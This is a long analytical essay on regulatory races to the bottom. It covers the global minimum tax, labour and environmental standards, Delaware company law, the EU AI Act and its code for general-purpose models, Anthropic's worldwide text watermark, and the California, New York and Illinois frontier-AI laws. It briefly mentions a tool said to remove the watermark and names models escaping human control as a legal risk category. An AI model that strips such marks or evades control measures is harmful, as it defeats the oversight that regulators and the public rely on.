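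The agreement still allows some competition. A company can exclude a percentage of its payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment from the profits subject to the top-up, so a country can still offer low taxes to firms that employ people there. Governments can also compete through subsidies and certain tax credits. The minimum works best against companies that report large profits in places where they have few workers.

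The United States helped negotiate the agreement under President Biden, but Congress did not adopt it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then proposed higher taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes they considered unfair to American firms. In June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, accepted an exemption for American companies, and Congress dropped the proposal. More than 140 countries agreed on the details in January 2026.

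Under this arrangement, groups with American parent companies still owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned there. But if that country does not charge one, no other country may collect it through the agreement's two backup rules, so the third and fourth rows of the table would not apply to an American group. The United States has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, but companies can average their taxes across countries, so high taxes paid elsewhere can offset low taxes in a tax haven.

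The exemption therefore weakens the pressure on low-tax countries to keep their top-up taxes. They would still have a reason to keep them for European and Japanese groups, as long as the rules still applied to those groups. An international tax floor did rise, and places that had profited from low rates changed their laws in response. But, as with the charge on flights, a US threat secured different treatment for American companies. This outcome is close to what Drezner would expect when a great power rejects a rule.

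### Who bears the cost of a lenient rule

Lenient labour and environmental rules, unlike lenient company law, mostly harm people outside the company, so Winter's reply to Cary is less useful here. Investors lose money if a state lets managers cheat shareholders, which gives them a reason to object, but they may gain if it lets a factory underpay its workers or pollute a river.

Swire considers a different defence of competition, by the law professor Richard Revesz. Revesz accepted that states competing for factories may adopt laxer pollution rules, but argued that these rules could still leave citizens better off by bringing jobs and growth. Swire answers that this works only if officials can measure the harm from pollution, if the pollution stays within the state, and if officials give residents as much weight as industry. He thinks all three assumptions often fail. The harm from a smokestack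 is spread over many people and years, while a company that threatens to move its plant can name the jobs at stake.

Child labour in the early twentieth century is one of the clearer examples. Some northern American states wanted to restrict it but feared that factories would move to southern states that still allowed it. This fear slowed reform even where voters supported it. Congress eventually set a federal minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941, so factories could no longer escape the restriction by moving to another state.

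### Labour standards across countries

In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati looked for similar competition between countries. They used scores from 1985 to 2002 for how well 135 countries protected workers' rights to form unions and bargain collectively. They tested whether one country's score depended on the scores of others, after allowing for differences such as income.

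When labour standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The relationship was stronger for labour practices, meaning how governments and employers treated workers, than for labour laws. It was also strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. A government competing for investment can stop enforcing its labour code without changing it, which is harder for voters and foreign critics to notice than a change in the law.

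A link of this kind does not by itself show whether countries are pulling one another's standards up or down, because it would appear in either case. Average practices worsened during the period, which fits a race to the bottom. But the study infers competition for investment from the pattern of scores, and doesn't show that investors moved between countries in search of weaker worker protections.

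In *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009), Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash asked whether exporting countries take on the labour standards of the countries that buy their goods, which could lower standards as well as raise them. A country that sells mainly to places with strong protections for workers would face pressure to improve its own, perhaps from clothing brands that fear a scandal. If its sales shifted to countries with weak protections, that pressure would fade.

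Their data covered 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries tended to have stronger labour laws if their export customers did, while the total amount they traded mattered much less. The link between exporters and their customers was weaker for labour practices than for laws. Perkins and Neumayer's study of car exhaust also found that the destination of exports mattered more than their volume.

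Together, the two studies suggest that strict customers influence the law in exporting countries, while competition among those countries influences how workers are treated. A government could satisfy buyers by improving its labour code and still attract investors by enforcing it loosely. Neither study tested this combination directly, and their data end in 2002, when China had only just joined the World Trade Organization. But they used similar measures over almost the same years, so differences in their data are unlikely to fully explain the different results for laws and practices.

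### Environmental management and environmental law

In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Prakash and Matthew Potoski found that export markets had a similar effect on how firms manage their environmental impact. They studied ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard introduced in 1996. To be certified, a firm must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for meeting them and let outside auditors check its procedures. They compared the number of certificates in 108 countries from 1996 to 2002. Firms in a country were more likely to adopt the standard if it was already common in the countries that bought their exports.

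Market pressure seldom spreads standards for how goods are made to countries that don't require them by law. A certificate makes this possible, because buyers can ask for one even though the goods look the same whether or not they meet the standard. An exporter whose customers never ask for a certificate has less reason to pay for one.

ISO 14001, however, requires only that a firm have a system for managing its environmental impact. It sets no limit on pollution, so a dirty factory can qualify if it follows its own procedures and obeys local law. The growth in certificates shows that trade can spread a management practice, but it is much weaker evidence that rivers became cleaner.

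Environmental law shows little sign of a general race to the bottom, at least in rich countries. The policies that Holzinger and colleagues tracked became much stricter over 30 years, including limits on factory pollution, which governments competing for factories would presumably have been tempted to relax. Competition may still have slowed the tightening, and the result does not cover poorer countries with weak enforcement.

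### When races happen

Races to the bottom are less common than the theory suggests. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, company law and finance. They conclude that a race occurs only if firms move in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. These two conditions rarely hold together. More often, local politics leads different places to choose different rules, and when rules do become more alike, it is usually through deliberate agreement or imitation.

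Their two conditions explain much of the difference between these cases. Pollution rules seldom meet either one, because they hardly affect where firms build and many governments write them for voters who want cleaner air. Company charters meet both unusually well. A company can change its legal home with a vote and some paperwork, and Delaware depends on charters for a large part of its budget. Delaware's new law, which came nine years after the survey, fits the conditions closely, since named companies threatened to leave and legislators responded within weeks.

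Companies also lose less by escaping these rules than by escaping rules on goods. A carmaker that refuses to meet California's exhaust limits loses its customers there, but a company that swaps its Delaware charter for a Nevada one can still sell to everyone in Delaware. TripAdvisor, the travel website, told shareholders that it had paid about $250,725 in Delaware franchise tax for 2022, and that Nevada would charge a $500 licence fee and $1,225 for filing a list of directors. The move would therefore save it about $249,000 a year.

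Strict rules can apply to capital, but a government has to attach them to something the company can't easily give up. Texas taxes companies on the business they do in the state. Law professors Edwards and Chatman, whose work Legal Theory Blog summarises, point out that a company cannot avoid that tax by moving its charter. Delaware's franchise tax depends on the charter alone, so a company can stop paying it by moving its charter to another state, without moving its operations.

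## The European Union's AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who offers an AI model or system in the Union, so a company cannot escape it by moving its charter or headquarters. The duties that matter most for frontier AI have applied since August 2025, but regulators have been able to enforce them only since August 2026, so there is still little evidence. One change that has clearly spread worldwide is a hidden watermark in text written by Anthropic's Claude models. Few governments have copied the Act closely.

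### What the Act requires of model developers

Most of the Act regulates AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, according to their risk. It bans some uses, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, and requires that chatbot users be told they are talking to a machine.

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as a base for other companies' products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these duties. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human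 control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the European market. So, as with the GDPR, only changes that reach people outside Europe count as spread.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models. It can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, pointed this out in September 2026 after incidents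 involving OpenAI's agents.

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since (Risto Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the Office to be able to check, for example, how much computing power a developer has used.

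Europe therefore has strong formal regulatory capacity, one of Bradford's five conditions, but it is largely unproven. Capacity is weaker still in the member states, which enforce many of the rules on AI systems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

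### The code and who signed it

The Act describes the duties of model developers in general terms. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that sets out these duties in more detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced ones. Companies that follow the safety chapter write down how they will assess and limit systemic risks, and give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model reaches the European market. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code.

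Euronews reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

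Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act itself, so its refusal was much less drastic than leaving the market. A year later it signed a second code, on marking AI-generated content, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### What applies and what the Union postponed

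In July 2026 the Union amended the timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules on high-risk uses were due to apply. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and adds the original dates.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
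| 2 February 2025 | The first bans | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and disclosure and marking of AI content | None for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems already on the market in August 2026, and bans on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | Added the grace period and the bans |
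| 2 December 2027 | Rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 |

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the Union did not postpone the duties for frontier developers, and that the amendment gave the AI Office more power over systems that run on general-purpose models.

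### Two forecasts from 2022

The delays make it hard to judge two detailed forecasts about the Act from 2022, when it was still a proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to spread through companies as well as governments. Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), expecting "a limited Brussels Effect" because software is easier to vary than a product from an assembly line.

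Engler compared two kinds of hiring software to explain why he expected the effect to differ so much. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from a single worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to keep a European version separate. A firm that builds hiring tools for individual employers already makes a different model for each language and job, so it could follow the European rules only where they apply and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, elsewhere.

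| Part of the Act | Siegmann and Anderljung | Engler | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products | Spread likely for some, such as medical devices | Strong effect, though foreign firms and governments would help to write the standards | Not yet in force |
| Hiring, credit and similar uses | Likely for some tools that manage workers, less so for credit scoring | Strong on international platforms, weak for local software | Not yet in force |
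| Disclosure and labelling | A modest chance of labels worldwide | Chatbot notices on most websites worldwide, less often in apps | Text watermarks worldwide from one leading developer |
| General-purpose models | Possible | No forecast | In force, but the effect abroad is hard to isolate |
| Foreign laws | Likely for parts of the Act, more so in China than in the United States | Moderate influence | Many loose resemblances, few close copies |

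Engler's forecast has so far been more accurate on labelling and foreign laws, the two subjects with some evidence. Chatbot notices should be the most likely requirement to spread, because adding one is trivial. Amy Worley, a data protection specialist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group, said in Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* that such notices had already spread, but the article gives no count. Both forecasts dealt mostly with high-risk uses, and neither can be judged on those before 2028.

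### A watermark that reaches everyone

The Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. In August 2026 Anthropic said that future Claude models would put a watermark in all the text they write, and gave the Act as its reason. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

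A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for instance, it might continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model picks between them at random, but with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

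Suppose, to simplify, that a text contains 200 choices between two equally good words. Ordinary text would agree with the key about 100 times by chance, and very rarely more than 120 times. Watermarked text would agree 200 times. If an editor replaced half of those words, the text would still agree about 150 times. The method doesn't work well on short passages, because ordinary text with only five such choices would agree on all five about once in 32 cases. The watermark is also weaker in computer code, which offers fewer free choices.

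Anthropic could legally have limited the watermark to Europe, but it applied the watermark worldwide because it did not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". This is unusually direct evidence of non-divisibility, since companies seldom explain why they did not make a second version. Anthropic also reports that the watermark adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model and has no measurable effect on quality, so limiting it to Europe would have saved little.

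Anthropic also said it would keep looking at other approaches, but it has since expanded its use of the watermark. By early December it was adding the watermark to older models and to text customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On that page, Anthropic promises marking "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide".

People outside Europe have gained less from the watermark than people in Europe, however, because most of them cannot check for it. Anthropic offers detection only to selected organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers and "EU civil society groups", although anyone can check the separate labels it attaches to files such as images. Some customers do not want the watermark, and one developer has released a tool that he says removes it. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow,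 describes complaints that the watermark may go further than the Act requires. If it does, part of what spread beyond Europe resulted from Anthropic's own judgment rather than from the Act.

### Labels that came before the law

The evidence from other companies is weaker. In February 2024, Meta announced how it would identify and label AI-generated content on its platforms (Reinisch 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). The Act came into force six months later, and its requirement to mark such content began to apply two years after that. Meta may have anticipated the law, since European negotiators had agreed on the main points in December 2023, but it also had its own reasons to worry about fake images.

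Google could likewise build on its existing watermark, SynthID, and an industry standard for labelling files. It supports the code's aim but warns in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) that overlapping labels could confuse people. OpenAI marks images and audio, and has said publicly that text will follow as standards mature. Neither company promises in its announcement to apply its measures for the code worldwide.

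China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, almost a year before Europe did. A company that sells in both places has two reasons to build a marking system, so a label on an image is poor evidence for the Brussels effect in particular. Anthropic's text watermark is better evidence because the company cited the European law as the reason for it.

Some duties help people abroad even if the company does not choose to extend them. A developer must publish a summary of its training content, which a publisher in Brazil can read as easily as one in Belgium. The safety reports that developers send to the AI Office are more like the full studies behind a REACH registration, which foreign regulators often cannot see.

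### Safety work on the model itself

Safety testing is the part of the code that matters most for frontier AI, and researchers disagree about whether it will spread. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both views. One is that AI rules are easier to divide by region than privacy rules were. On this view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers full documentation and give everyone else the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little because the developer has already covered the main expense, building the model.

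However, the code's safety measures apply to the model rather than the products built on it. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, it has little reason to train a second one that helps. Testing is also mostly a one-off cost, and Siegmann and Anderljung identified requirements with one-off costs as the most likely to spread.

The second view is more convincing for changes made during training. But developers also rely on filters that run alongside a model, and they could set these differently by country. A developer could also release a model in the United States first and finish the European report later, so Americans would use it before the European duties applied.

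Even if the tests protect people everywhere, the Act may not be why companies run them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies for testing dangerous capabilities by May 2024, more than a year before the code. The code turned parts of these policies into a way of meeting a legal duty. That may stop companies from abandoning them, which would be valuable but very hard to observe.

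### Products that reached Europe late

Companies can also respond to strict rules by keeping a product out of the market. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after releasing it in the United States and Britain. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, and brought them to iPhones there in April 2025. Meta's AI assistant also arrived late, in March 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama models that process images as well as text excluded developers based in the EU.

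We can learn little about the AI Act from these cases. Privacy regulators raised concerns about Bard and Meta's assistant, while Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a European competition law for large technology platforms. Meta also complained more broadly about an unpredictable regulatory environment. All four decisions came before the AI Act's duties for model developers began. The cases do show that companies can treat Europe as a separate market for AI at a tolerable cost, for at least a year or so. Most of the products eventually launched there, which suggests that the market is too large to give up. It is less clear which model versions are now on sale in Europe. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say when journalists asked in September 2026.

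### The 47 per cent

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the public disclosures of 2,973 companies and found that, of the firms that cited the Act, 47 per cent had their headquarters outside the Union. This is the most widely quoted figure on the Act's influence. In the Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari presents it as a sign that the rules are shaping practice well beyond Europe.

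The figure is based on a small number of companies. Only 13 per cent of the sample, about 386 firms, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53 per cent, or about 205, cited the Act, and 47 per cent of those, or about 96, were foreign. Foreign firms that cited the Act therefore made up roughly 3 per cent of the sample.

The 47 per cent figure also depends on which companies were sampled. If four fifths of the 2,973 companies were based outside the Union, then about 4 per cent of the foreign firms cited the Act, compared with about 18 per cent of the European ones, and the figure would suggest that the Act matters mainly within the Union. The share of American information technology firms in the data that cited the Act is more informative. It was one in five, or about 18 companies by the article's percentages.

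Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But Hajdari also writes that the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the Union, so being based elsewhere doesn't exempt a company. Many of the 96 are technology firms with European customers, and they may just be reporting on a law they must follow.

A company can cite the Act without changing its conduct. Foreign firms that cited it did better than European companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. But only 12.4 per cent of all companies surveyed had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Even among those most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The foundation says the effect "is not yet broad-based". Its data show which companies are paying attention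 to the Act, and repeating the survey after 2027 could show whether their practices changed.

### Foreign laws that resemble the Act

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether governments have copied the rules for models. They examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in 20 jurisdictions, including the Union, that have no frontier developer of their own. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

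Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Duties usually fell on the companies that use AI, and the regulator was usually one that already supervised those companies for other reasons. Outside the Union, no jurisdiction in the study had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

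Other countries have copied the European terms but mostly not the duties on developers. Individual laws show the same pattern. The table draws on a 2025 review by CEPA, a think tank in Washington, and adds later developments.

| Country | What resembles the Act | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Duties for "high-impact" AI, and transparency | No compulsory outside audit, and fines of at most about €21,000 |
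| Brazil | A bill that sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk | The Senate weakened some rules before approving it in late 2024, and the lower house had still to act |
| Canada | A bill with a similar approach to risk | It lapsed in January 2025 |
| Peru | Two laws that follow the European approach | Weak arrangements for oversight |
| Norway | The Act itself | Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which takes over much of the Union's market law |
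| Switzerland | Little | The government prefers narrow changes to existing laws |

South Korea's law is the most important of these because it has been in force since January 2026 in a large economy with its own AI industry. Like the European Act, it makes developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power assess and reduce risks, though its computing threshold is ten times as high. Schwab and colleagues count risk assessment separately from evaluation, so this requirement does not contradict their finding. The maximum fine for a model developer in Europe is at least €15 million, about 700 times the South Korean maximum.

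South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, before any of the European duties applied. Vogel's account requires exporters who have already paid to comply with the foreign rules, and South Korea could not yet have had any. Its officials also had no results from the European rules to learn from. They borrowed the EU's way of classifying AI but attached much milder duties to it. Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which passed laws in late 2025 that sort AI by risk, had little more European experience to draw on.

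Brazil's bill is closer to a real copy because it adopts the Act's structure. Norway's adoption is complete, but it follows from a treaty, so it isn't evidence about the effect of market pressure. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia have chosen lighter approaches.

CEPA suggests why fewer countries have copied the AI Act than the GDPR. The Act combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one long law that even European lawyers find hard to follow. Most governments also expect AI to bring more benefits than risks. The Act offers foreign governments no reward comparable to the GDPR's adequacy decisions.

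### Whether other countries should copy it

Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, thinks the Brussels effect is the wrong model. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (2025), he argues that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so governments will try different ones, watch the results and borrow selectively. The Union would then learn from other governments as much as it teaches them. He points out that much of the Act consists of procedures for deciding later what is safe, which leaves room for such learning.

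Crum's argument describes the variety of foreign laws better than Bradford's theory does. But governments have hardly begun to change their rules because of evidence from abroad, which is the essential step in his argument. The Union postponed its high-risk rules mainly because of complaints at home and unfinished technical standards. Crum also wrote before enforcement started, and his argument concerns the Act as a whole. But frontier models come from very few companies, which is closer to the conditions Bradford had in mind.

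Marco Almada and Anca Radu, legal scholars whose argument Crum summarises, fear that other countries might copy a weakness in the Act. It protects fundamental rights with methods taken from product safety law, in which officials estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. These methods work better for a lift or a toy than for a hiring program that slightly disadvantages one group in each of a million decisions, since no single decision looks serious. A treaty that followed the same model would make the weakness harder to correct. The objection is stronger for the rules on high-risk uses than for those on frontier models, where the main concern is large-scale physical harm. The danger is limited for now because other countries have been slow to copy the Act.

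Other critics object to the cost. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, estimated that the proposed Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. The European researchers whose cost data it used replied that the center had applied their figures far too widely. Their highest estimate applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of the European market. The center's estimate also predates the rules for general-purpose models. Even without a precise figure, governments of countries with few AI companies may reasonably hesitate, for fear that compliance costs would leave them with fewer.

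### American pressure and the search for a treaty

The American government has opposed European digital rules more openly than it opposed REACH or the GDPR. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December his trade officials named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in the United States. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country. Some of the companies at risk had nothing to do with the dispute, as with Airbus when China threatened it over the aviation charge.

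Most of these threats concerned rules on online platforms and digital taxes, but they also affected the debate about AI. Crum writes that American pressure, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The Union then delayed the high-risk rules, which burden thousands of European businesses, but kept to the schedule for the advanced-model duties, which fall mainly on American developers. If Washington's threats had been the main cause of the delay, the Union would more likely have done the opposite. The threats may yet have more effect on enforcement, since the AI Office still has to decide whether to fine an American company.

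They have also made an international minimum harder to reach. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits governments to protect human rights and democracy when they use the technology. It lets each country decide how to apply those principles to private companies and does not require anyone to test a frontier model. The Paris summit produced only a general statement, which China signed but the United States and Britain did not.

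The Union renewed its efforts after the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

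## Frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

While the US federal government was opposing European rules on AI, three American states passed their own laws on frontier models. California acted first, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed its model within a year. All three laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they have published. Congress could override all three with a single statute.

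### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risks. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

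A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

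The company must review its framework every year and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations.

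SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own promises, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Publishing the frameworks is supposed to counter this by letting outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its commitments. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the state lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and uses the evidence they disclose to check their claims and write better rules later.

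California's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. California would have to prove 600 violations to impose the same amount.

According to the law's preamble, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so, as with the European code, it is hard to tell how much safety work the law has caused. The law does make such a framework harder to abandon, and it applies to any developer that reaches the threshold later.

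### Customers and headquarters

SB 53 doesn't say what connection a developer must have with California. By contrast, a proposed ballot measure that campaigners submitted to the California Attorney General would have applied to companies that do their main frontier research in the state or have at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. It would have excluded activity entirely outside California that had no material connection to the state's users, facilities or staff.

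Without such a clause, the courts would have to decide how far SB 53 reaches. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and judges have long read this as a limit on what one state can do to businesses in another. The investment firm a16z, which backs AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud. SB 53 goes further by covering how companies develop and test models. But effects outside a state do not automatically make its law invalid. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised elsewhere.

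California has two kinds of power over developers. The Governor of California (2025) described the state as the world's fourth-largest economy and the home of 32 of the 50 top AI companies. Its economy gives it the kind of market power Bradford describes, because few developers would give up Californian customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. Its courts can also easily reach the offices, staff and managers of the companies based there, which gives it a second kind of power, closer to Delaware's power over the companies it charters.

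Some duties depend mainly on a developer having customers in California, while others depend more on where it does its work. A developer must publish a model report when it releases a model, and the state can justify this requirement by citing the Californians who will use the model. But the regular reports on internal use may concern a model that no customer ever uses, so a developer that moved its research to Texas would have a better argument that California had no authority to regulate that work. The whistleblower protections also depend largely on employees being in the state.

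A state's power over companies located there is weaker because they can move. But a laboratory is much harder to move than a corporate charter, because the company must persuade hundreds of sought-after researchers to relocate. Threats to leave will be more credible if the rules become much more expensive to follow, or if they prohibit research that another state allows.

New York and Illinois have far fewer leading developers than California, so their influence comes mainly from the customers a developer would lose by leaving. A developer that earns 3 per cent of its revenue in Illinois would give up $15 million in sales by leaving the state if its total revenue were $500 million, and $600 million if it were $20 billion. Complying with the state's law would probably not cost the larger developer 40 times as much, so the largest developers, which matter most for frontier safety, are the least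 likely to leave.

People in other states and countries get some of the benefits automatically, since anyone can read a published framework. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, the first due by January 2027. State officials may pass the full reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

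### How New York and Illinois changed the model

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill originally required outside audits, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, the negotiators made the changes to align many of the bill's provisions with California's.

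Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows the other two but includes the audit requirement that New York had dropped. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 calculations | The same | The same |
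| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Filings on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

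New York's law was narrowed to match California's in some respects but is stricter in others. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the differences minor but meaningful and consider the convergence more important. New York also created an office to oversee developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), which describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as apparently coordinated.

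The Illinois audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework meets a state standard, so a company that promises little can pass. The audit still provides important information, because outsiders can read a framework but can't see whether employees follow it. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so nobody yet knows how well it works.

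One state's stricter provisions may change what developers do in the other two, even if those states never adopt them. A company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by taking the 15 days California allows. It is also likely to use one framework everywhere, so an audit for Illinois would check promises that also apply in the other states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary framework that one company designed to fit all three laws. The law firm sees this as a sign that the industry may be adopting the states' standard nationwide.

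### Whether states settle in the middle

The similarities between the three laws fit the argument in *The Race to the Middle* that states often settle on familiar, moderate rules. New York moved closer to California's law after the New York legislature had passed a stronger bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

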